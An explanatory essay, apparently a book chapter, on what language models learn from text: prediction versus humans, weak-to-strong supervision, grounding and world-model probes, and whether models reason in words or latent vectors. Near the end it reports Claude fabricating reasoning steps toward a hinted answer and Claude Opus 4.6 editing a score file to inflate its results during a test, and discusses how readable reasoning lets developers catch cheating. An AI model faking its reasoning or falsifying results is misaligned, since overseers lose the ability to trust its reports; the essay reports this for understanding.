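Language models surpassed people years ago at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built an online game in which players read part of a web page and guessed the next token, then saw the right answer and guessed the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same kind of text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who each made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

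This comparison is slightly unfair to people, who don't normally think in tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

A single guess isn't enough to calculate a player's loss. In a second game, players saw two possible next tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 had produced, and gave the odds that each was real. Shlegeris and colleagues used these odds to estimate the players' loss, which was worse than the smallest GPT-2 model's. The estimate is rough because players could choose from only eleven levels of confidence and some found the scoring confusing.

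GPT-2 was nevertheless much worse than people at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, explain that predicting text is a different task from writing it. Predicting web text requires knowing a huge number of facts, such as how often rare names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have predicted text better than people because they remember more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning.

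Later work suggests that models and people predict differently. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), as models get more accurate, their predictions match human data better up to a point, then worse. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) notes that asking someone for a single next word may not capture the rapid, graded predictions they make while reading, so people may be better predictors than the guessing game suggests.

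Cotton-Barratt expected base models to level off near human ability. These results show that prediction doesn't level off there, since a small network can predict text better than people can, and larger networks keep improving. But GPT-2 surpassed people at prediction without learning to write as well as they do.

### Learning from a weaker model

In the chess experiment, the model learned everything from its teachers. A pretrained model can also outdo a teacher by drawing on what it has already learned from other text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), including Aschenbrenner and Sutskever, studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of the people.

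They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task, such as judging whether a review was positive. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much stronger model on its labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on the correct answers. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model and this comparison model the student closed. If the weak model scored 60%, the comparison model 90% and the student 75%, the student recovered

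(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%

of the gap. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model that learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra term in the loss, which rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%.

The method worked less well on chess puzzles, where students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. It also worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, where students typically recovered about 10%.

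Most examples had a label from only one teacher, so the students didn't just cancel out random errors by majority vote. Burns and colleagues think the strong models already knew how to do many of the tasks, and that the labels mainly showed them which task to do. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that a little further training can bring out abilities a model already has. But longer training on the weak labels often made the students worse, because they began to copy the teacher's mistakes. A student that fit unlimited labels perfectly would become a copy of its teacher.

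GPT-4's pretraining text also included people's work on similar tasks, which Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". So although the student did better than its immediate teacher, it may not have done better than the people who wrote that text. They warn that abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out, because the pretraining text would contain no examples of them.

Theoretical work since then has mostly supported this account. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the teacher's labels help only if pretraining has already brought the student close enough to a good solution. The student then improves until the teacher's systematic errors stop it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the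 risk of overfitting to its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple linear models and finds that, in some cases, the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels is neither too small nor too large.

AI agents have since found much better training methods, at least for small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report an experiment on judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see how each scored against the correct answers. This feedback wouldn't exist if nobody knew the answers. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods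 on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance.

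## How much of the world can be learned from text alone

The experiments on imitation compared models with the people who wrote their training data. But people can check what they write against the world, for example by tasting a cake before writing down its recipe. A model trained only on text can't do this, and some linguists and philosophers think it therefore never learns what the words are about.

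### The octopus argument

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects those marks to what a speaker wants to communicate. They argued that pretraining gives a model only the form.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) retells. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it breaks the connection and starts answering A in B's place. Most of its replies seem sensible.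 Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand the instructions, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Guerzhoy (2024) writes in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that they also predict difficult enough questions would always expose the octopus.

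Part of this argument is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that a translation program that built a rich model of the world from language alone, and used it to interpret every sentence, would still have no access to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. The prediction that the octopus would give itself away is more useful because researchers can test it, although the result depends on what A happens to ask. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the octopus test has the same severe drawbacks as the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person.

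Some philosophers reply that the relations between words resemble the relations between things. Someone who knew a city could probably identify the stations on its underground map with all the names removed, because the lines cross in a distinctive pattern. If language has a similarly distinctive pattern, a model might learn a lot about the world's structure from it. A language model also has much more information than the octopus, since it trains on encyclopaedia entries about coconuts and textbooks about levers as well as on conversations.

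*Language writ large* takes the opposite view, that language models completely lack the connection to perception and action that lets people link words to things. It suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from regularities in language. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes settling the question by comparing models trained with and without sensory input. If both represent a concept in the same way, there is little reason to think sensory input mattered for that concept.

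### LeCun's table

In a 2022 interview, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he believed that no text in the world explains this. Aschenbrenner later noted that only a year after the interview, GPT-4 could reason about such things with ease.

LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone had written the fact down, but a lot of text depends on it. Examples include descriptions of waiters wheeling trolleys of food to tables, a cup falling off a desk when someone bumps it, and passengers sleeping while a train carries them to another city. A model can learn what these cases have in common without reading a sentence that states it. GPT-4 isn't a clean test of learning from text alone, though, because it also trained on images.

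Models took longer to learn other everyday facts. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (March 2023) found it fairly easy to make GPT-4 say outrageous things about ordinary objects, for example with a question about eating soup without a spoon. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review, still attributes such failures largely to text itself. It also says that language models struggle with formal physics, but the best models it names there are o1 and o3-mini, which newer models have overtaken.

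Physicists have since checked six leading physics tests and found many errors in the questions and the grading. Correcting these errors raised the score on one test, CMT-Benchmark, from 61.0% to 87.2%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) concludes that the best models now answer well-defined text questions in physics almost perfectly.

Models have done worse with pictures of much simpler physics. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested models on images of levers, balancing objects and moving bodies. Scores ranged from 25%, about what guessing would get, to 85%. GPT-5 answered 70% of the lever questions correctly. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so these scores are probably out of date, but they suggest that a model can learn the law of the lever and still fail to apply it to a picture of a lever.

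### Looking inside a model

Answers alone can't show whether a model has worked something out or has remembered a similar sentence. Researchers therefore also examine the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They often train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some fact from those vectors.

The most famous experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal. It could have done this by learning which moves tend to follow each other, or by keeping track of the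 board.

To find out, the researchers recorded the model's vectors during many games and trained a probe to use them to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest probes, called linear probes, can only compute weighted sums. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), for example, each vector had 512 numbers, and the probe calculated three scores for each of the 64 squares. Linear probes did poorly in the original experiment, but a more complex probe predicted the board with high accuracy.

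But a complex enough probe might work out the board for itself from a record of the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that linear probes worked well when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Researchers had first tried to detect black and white discs, but a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every time the turn passes, so a weighted sum that detects "mine" can't detect "black".

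A probe can show that information is present in a model's vectors, but not that the model uses it. Both groups tested whether it does by changing the vectors to represent a different board, and the model's moves changed to suit that board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

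An essay in The Gradient objects that Othello is an unusually favourable case. The list of moves determines the whole board, whereas "she left the cup by the sink" could describe countless different kitchens. The experiment shows that next-token prediction can recover a hidden world when the text determines it, but it leaves open how much of our world can be worked out from text.

Models can learn some of the world's structure from text alone. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the approximate latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures, from Llama 2's internal vectors. People write a great deal about where places are and when things happened, so this is less surprising than it may sound. Still, the model had arranged scattered remarks into something like a map and a timeline without being trained to.

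### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can also predict well without seeming to have a sensible picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as its origin, destination and turns, such as "N NW NE E". The most accurate model, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99% of the time.

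Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the model's routes implied. It was a tangle, with streets running in physically impossible directions. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added errors to real routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. The model's directions also got much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

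Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. They could identify 99.6% of the 4,516 intersections from the model's vectors with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used this information. When they changed its recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model made the right final move in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could check. To find the streets, they inserted an intersection into the vectors, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersections became more active. The correct one ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

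According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model goes wrong because it loses its place on the map. It stores 4,516 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so it can't give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. On average, an intersection's direction is about 48° from its nearest neighbour's. Activating one therefore also activates the other at about

cos 48° ≈ 0.67

of its strength. This does little harm while the signal for the current position is strong. When it weakens, the wrong intersection can win, and the model may then make a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi really is. The tests made this more likely, because the typical trip began 32 moves from its destination, compared with 9 in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these trips, and on about a quarter of those with forced detours. Strengthening the position signal or removing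 the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

So the tangled map doesn't show that the model failed to learn the streets. A successful probe also guarantees little, since a model with an accurate map can still get lost on journeys longer than those it trained on.

Vafa and colleagues found a different problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model to predict planets' orbits accurately, then trained it a little further to predict forces. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to work out that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But the forces this model predicted fit a nonsensical formula.

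Vafa and colleagues call this method an inductive bias probe, because it tests what a model tends to assume when it has little data. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that models also did poorly on the probe for Othello. They predicted legal moves accurately but were bad at inferring the arrangement of the discs. This result is compatible with the earlier experiments because the two kinds of probe measure different things. A model's vectors can contain the board without the model relying on it when it learns a new task. The difference matters in practice, because models that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the underlying world.

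The planetary result counts less against language models than against the hope that prediction always uncovers causes. Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so it is possible to predict where a planet will be without knowing the law of gravity. Unlike a model trained on orbits, a language model doesn't have to discover that law, because Newton's explanation can be in its training text.

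### Colour, smell and movement

The senses are a harder test, because nobody has written a theory of a rose's smell that could replace smelling one. Still, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) notes that in 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. Raja Marjieh and colleagues later asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. The answers correlated with people's, and those about colours roughly reproduced the colour wheel. A model can therefore learn that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen any of them.

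In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison. They asked four models about 4,442 words, using questions psychologists had previously put to thousands of people. Seven questions were about general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were about how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five were about how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. For "flower", one question was how much people experience it by smelling, and another was how much they experience it by moving the torso.

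People don't fully agree about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. They counted the questions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less:

| Model | Trained on | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
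| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text didn't match people on any question about the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that movements are harder to learn about without making them.

They also think that images helped. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), measured how closely the models' rankings of words matched people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the question about sight, GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. On the question about feet and legs, where pictures should help less, the scores were 0.38 and 0.58. In the final study, the strength of a question's connection to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's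 improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to separate the effects of these differences. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.08 between people's rankings of words for sight and those of GPT-4o-mini, a later model that also accepts images. So training on images doesn't ensure that a model rates words as people do.

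Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 words. The model's pattern of similarities between words came to match people's more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58. The added training data contained only words and numbers. Either the model already had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to express it on the rating scale, or the ratings supplied that knowledge as text. In both cases, it is hard to treat a low score on such questions as proof that a model needs a body.

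Even for abstract ideas, models' answers differ from people's. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. For abstract words, people's lists contain a lot about feelings, bodies and social life. The study found a large and consistent gap between people's answers and those of 21 models. But it also found signs of internal features for sensations, movements and social concepts inside Google's Gemma models. The models may therefore contain more information about such things than their answers show when someone asks what a word means.

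### Do models of text and models of images converge?

If text and images both reflect the same world, a model trained on either might form much the same picture of it. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. They suggested that models become more alike as they get larger and train on more data of any kind.

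In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain how Huh and colleagues measured this. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar vectors and the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many of the ten pictures had their captions on the second list. The language model was trained without pictures, so any agreement beyond chance would have to come from what captions and pictures have in common.

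When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with one pair of models, the score was 0.135. On average, 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues had also found that better language models agreed more closely with image models.

With only 1,024 pictures, though, two models may agree because each picture has few close matches. If the collection contains three cars, both models will group them together. With millions of pictures, the image model might group cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model groups captions that name the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million picture-caption pairs, the score fell to 0.008, which is less than one shared neighbour for every ten pictures. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed in agreement as the collection grew.

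An agreement score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance would produce in such a large collection. When Koepke and colleagues counted a fixed 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of only the nearest ten, the score stayed about the same however many pictures they added. They conclude that text and image models agree on broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. They also found that the trend towards closer agreement levels off in recent language models, and that more detailed captions don't close the gap.

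Their result is a problem for anyone who takes the hypothesis to mean that text can replace images. That inference was already doubtful, because if all kinds of data lead models to the same outcome, the hypothesis supports training on images alone as much as training on text alone.

Two later papers give more support to convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether the similarities affect what models do. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a text-only model's vectors that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then rotated the whole set of directions to fit a model that describes images. When they added the rotated vector for a word such as "dog" to the model's internal representation of part of an image, the model reported that object in that part. The method also worked on an image classifier trained without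 any text. This is much stronger evidence than matching neighbours, but it concerns the names of objects, and Koepke and colleagues also found agreement on broad categories of this kind.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separate models using JEPA, LeCun's design, learn the same representation up to a rotation if they train on pairs of observations of the same scene, whether the observations are pictures or text. The paper treats next-token prediction as a JEPA with badly chosen pairs, because it pairs parts of one document that may describe different things. In the experiments, models trained on well-chosen pairs needed 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with image models. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with two image models more closely than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion.

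This suggests that text contains more information about the visible world than language models extract from it. But extracting more requires knowing which texts describe the same scene, and ordinary web pages rarely indicate this. Collections with several captions per photograph do, but only because people looked at the photographs.

### What robots need besides text

Captions contain even less of the knowledge needed to move objects. Video seems to supply some of it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible, to test whether models could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. Models trained with the JEPA approach, which learned by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos, showed an understanding that objects continue to exist and keep their shape.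 Language models that accept video and models that predicted every pixel scored closer to chance. Since the pixel models also learned from video, the training method mattered as well as the kind of data. LeCun is one of the researchers, so he was testing his own proposal. Newer multimodal models may do better.

Work on robots shows more directly which knowledge carries over from a model that has never moved anything. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from text and images, and train it further on recordings of a robot's camera views and movements. Because the original model learned from images too, the results don't isolate the effect of text.

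*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) used a tabletop task involving emoji to test how much web knowledge a robot model keeps from the vision-language model it was built on. The task separates recognising the right symbol, which a model can learn from the web, from moving the arm, which it can't. Little of the web knowledge survived when the vision-language model was only a starting point for training on robot data, but more survived when the developers continued the original kind of training alongside the robot training. So a robot that fails to recognise something may have lost knowledge that its original model had.

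Robot recordings are also scarce. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) says there is orders of magnitude less robot data than text and image data for training vision-language models, so heavy training on it may damage a model's general abilities. Its system, RoboDawn, leaves the model's general knowledge intact by giving the model a simple set of controls and putting a few demonstrations in its context, much as Google put a Kalamang grammar in Gemini's.

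*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) goes further and uses no demonstrations at first. It gives an ordinary vision-language model an explicit description of the movements available to the robot. The model could then carry out some tasks with objects without having trained on robot actions. It had learned enough about objects and instructions to choose sensible movements once it had a way to express them. This is more than the octopus argument would suggest, although the model had been trained on images as well as text.

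Choosing a movement is easier than making it accurately. A robot reaching for a cup needs the distance to the handle in centimetres, and *VLMs are Native Action Models* finds that precise control depends on getting such measurements right. Further training on the robot improved the model's existing skills and taught it new tasks.

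## Whether models are confined to thinking in human language

A model that learns from text doesn't have to reason in text. Its output has to consist of tokens, but its internal computation doesn't. If you ask a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it writes the Chinese word for "big", but it arrives at that word by computing with vectors of numbers, which aren't in any language. People who say that models think in words usually mean the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out. How much human language limits a model's thinking depends on how much of its reasoning has to be written out.

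### How much a token carries

At each position in a text, the network starts with a vector for the token there and changes it in a series of stages called layers. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token, but almost none of the other information in it appears in the text.

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their largest models, but suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each vector has 8,000 numbers, stored in 16 bits each. A token can then carry at most

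log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

while the vector takes up

8,000 × 16 = 128,000 bits

or about 7,700 times as much. This overstates how much useful content the vector has, because many of its numbers vary together and tiny changes in them make no difference to what the network does. But a token usually carries much less than 16.6 bits too, because most tokens are partly predictable. In the melting-ice example, the choice between "melted" and "started" carries only 0.88 bits.

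The vector also remains available after the program has picked a token, because attention lets the network use earlier computations at later positions. But this information can't move back down through the layers. The tenth layer can use what the ninth layer computed for earlier tokens, but not what the fiftieth did. Only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. If a network has 80 layers and a calculation needs 200 layers' worth of sequential steps, the model can't finish it without writing something down.

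A model can write down some results without losing anything it needs, such as "340" when working out 17 × 24. It loses more when writing down a slight preference among six possible approaches, because that would take a paragraph to describe.

### Concepts that several languages share

Researchers have found that language models often use the same internal patterns for several languages. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. These activated a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages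 was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found that the models used very similar features across languages, and that language-specific processing appeared in the later layers.

So a model that answers in Chinese isn't confined to Chinese concepts. But every language tested has a word for "large", so the experiments don't show that a model can use concepts no language has a word for.

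Arithmetic gives better evidence that a model can use a method it didn't learn from a description. When Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, one part of the network estimates the total while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

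This is a small example, and the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. In the earlier experiments on board positions and street maps, networks also represented things without putting them into words.

### Silent words

More recent work suggests that words matter more to a model's internal reasoning than the size of its vectors might imply. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change to the vector at each layer affects the tokens the model produces, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction in the vectors for each token in the vocabulary. They could then list the words whose directions were most active at any point in a text. They call this part of the model's activity the J-space,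 after the Jacobian, a table of how changes in one set of numbers affect another.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction became active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

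The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The English word "big" was active alongside the Chinese one. Replacing the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This fits the evidence for shared concepts if those concepts are linked most strongly to English words.

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activity, but some abilities depended on it heavily. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether texts were positive or negative, and found facts in passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning, however, fell almost to zero. In another test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced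 "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The researchers tested whether models reason in words by finding the pattern for a concept such as "China" without using the word's direction, then splitting that pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped it from influencing the J-space.

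But these tests all used concepts that have names. The method also finds only directions linked to single tokens, so it would miss an idea that has no token. The experiments therefore do not show whether a model can reason with a concept that nobody has named.

Even within the J-space, a model can hold much more than it can write in one token. The researchers found about 25 directions meaningfully active at a time. Choosing 25 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, as much as 20 tokens can carry, even without counting how strongly each word is active. The words don't have to form a sentence. The J-space also exists in base models, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

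### Reasoning in vectors

If a written token loses so much, a model might reason better by passing its vectors on directly. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model uses its final vector to pick a token, then looks up a standard vector for that token to use as the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the final vector as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times after the question, then goes back to ordinary tokens to write the answer.

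The network has to learn to use these vectors, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. They began with problems that had full written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or more vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss covered only the remaining words, so the vectors had to help predict those words but didn't have to encode the missing steps. The network could therefore learn vectors that were more useful than the original sentences.

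The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, using logic puzzles that took up to six steps. In a simplified example, Alex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a fep, and wugs and feps belong to further categories. The task is to work out whether Alex is a zom or a blick. Someone reasoning in writing has to start with either wugs or feps and may follow the wrong one for several steps.

The version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning often made up connections or ended at the wrong category. Coconut was more accurate, and its accuracy rose as it used vectors for more of the steps. The vectors also improved accuracy on a set of school maths problems, but Hao and colleagues claim an advantage over written reasoning only for certain logic problems that need a lot of search.

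They think Coconut does well on such problems because one vector can represent several possible next steps at once. The model can keep both wugs and feps as options and drop one later, much like breadth-first search, in which a program explores all the paths from a starting point together. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that gives this some theoretical support. To check whether two points in a network are connected, latent reasoning needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to the size of the network, whereas written reasoning may need a number that grows with its square. For 100 points, that is very roughly 100 steps against 10,000.

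Latent reasoning seems to keep more possibilities open than written reasoning, but to be worse at settling on the right one. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) compared the answers that models produced after the same number of steps of each. With 100 attempts at each problem, latent reasoning was over 20% better at producing at least one correct answer. But its most common answer was correct less often, by around 3 to 4% when the models had taken more steps.

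### Does it work in larger models?

The early results came from very small models. According to Fan and colleagues, latent methods matched written reasoning on models such as GPT-2 but fell behind on models with more than a billion parameters, and the gap grew with size. They attribute this partly to training, because each word in a written solution gives the network an exact target, while a latent step has only an indirect one, so the vectors can drift away from any meaningful calculation.

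Their own method, LOTUS, puts a block of blank positions between the question and the answer. The network processes all these positions together several times, using the same parameters each time. The model is trained to predict a particular word of a written solution at each position, and to reach the right answer from the whole block. In use, it produces the answer directly from the block's vectors, without ever writing these words out.

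Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It scored within one percentage point of written reasoning on the school maths problems it was trained for, and higher on average on other maths tests. Its reasoning stage was 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning when the solutions were short mathematical expressions, and 6.9 times as fast when they were ordinary sentences. Fan and colleagues believe no earlier latent method had closed the gap with written reasoning at this size.

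The LOTUS result is good evidence that a model can reason without writing, but weaker evidence that it can have thoughts that words can't express. LOTUS did well because its training tied the vectors closely to words. When Fan and colleagues converted the vectors back into tokens, they mostly recovered the steps of the written solutions. They also found some valid steps that the solutions lacked, so the vectors contained more than one written chain. Three billion parameters is also small, so the result doesn't show that latent reasoning would beat written reasoning in the largest models.

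Researchers also have trouble telling why a chain of thought helps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that they should look for reasoning mainly in a model's internal vectors, and shouldn't assume that the written chain describes it accurately. It also points out that asking for a chain of thought makes the model both write visible steps and do more computation. Hao and colleagues mention experiments in which models improved on some problems by writing meaningless filler such as dots. The filler worked well for problems whose parts a network can solve at the same time, but it probably can't replace written steps when each step depends on the one before.

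### Why developers still use written reasoning

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) says written reasoning is still the dominant approach because people can interpret it and use it to guide training. Anthropic's July 2026 account of the J-space describes a chain of thought as text that a model writes to itself. Leading developers describe written chains when they discuss their reasoning models, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to rule out some latent reasoning as well.

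Those chains may not stay in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't reward a chain of thought for being readable, so long training can produce private shorthand, odd uses of words, or a mixture of languages. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and the model mixed languages in its chains of thought. For the later R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and found that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

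Models may not have to think in human language, even if they write only English words. The vocabulary limits how much information a model can put in each token, but it doesn't fix what the model uses the token to mean. A model could in principle use English words as a code of its own.

Developers have good reason to keep a model's reasoning in readable language. They can read a chain of thought to find out why a model made a mistake, or whether it is cheating on a task. Latent reasoning would remove much of this record, though the record is imperfect even when it is readable. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number and gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to the hinted answer.

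Tools for reading the vectors could partly replace readable reasoning. During a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a file of scores to make its results look better, and the word "manipulation" became active in its J-space as it typed the false values. But these tools are new and incomplete, while anyone can read a sentence. Developers could also compromise. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, describes hybrid systems that alternate between latent reasoning and written steps. For now, a developer would need a large gain in ability or speed to justify giving up readable reasoning.

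### Thought without language in people

Critics of language models often cite evidence about the human brain. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the cognitive scientists Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought.

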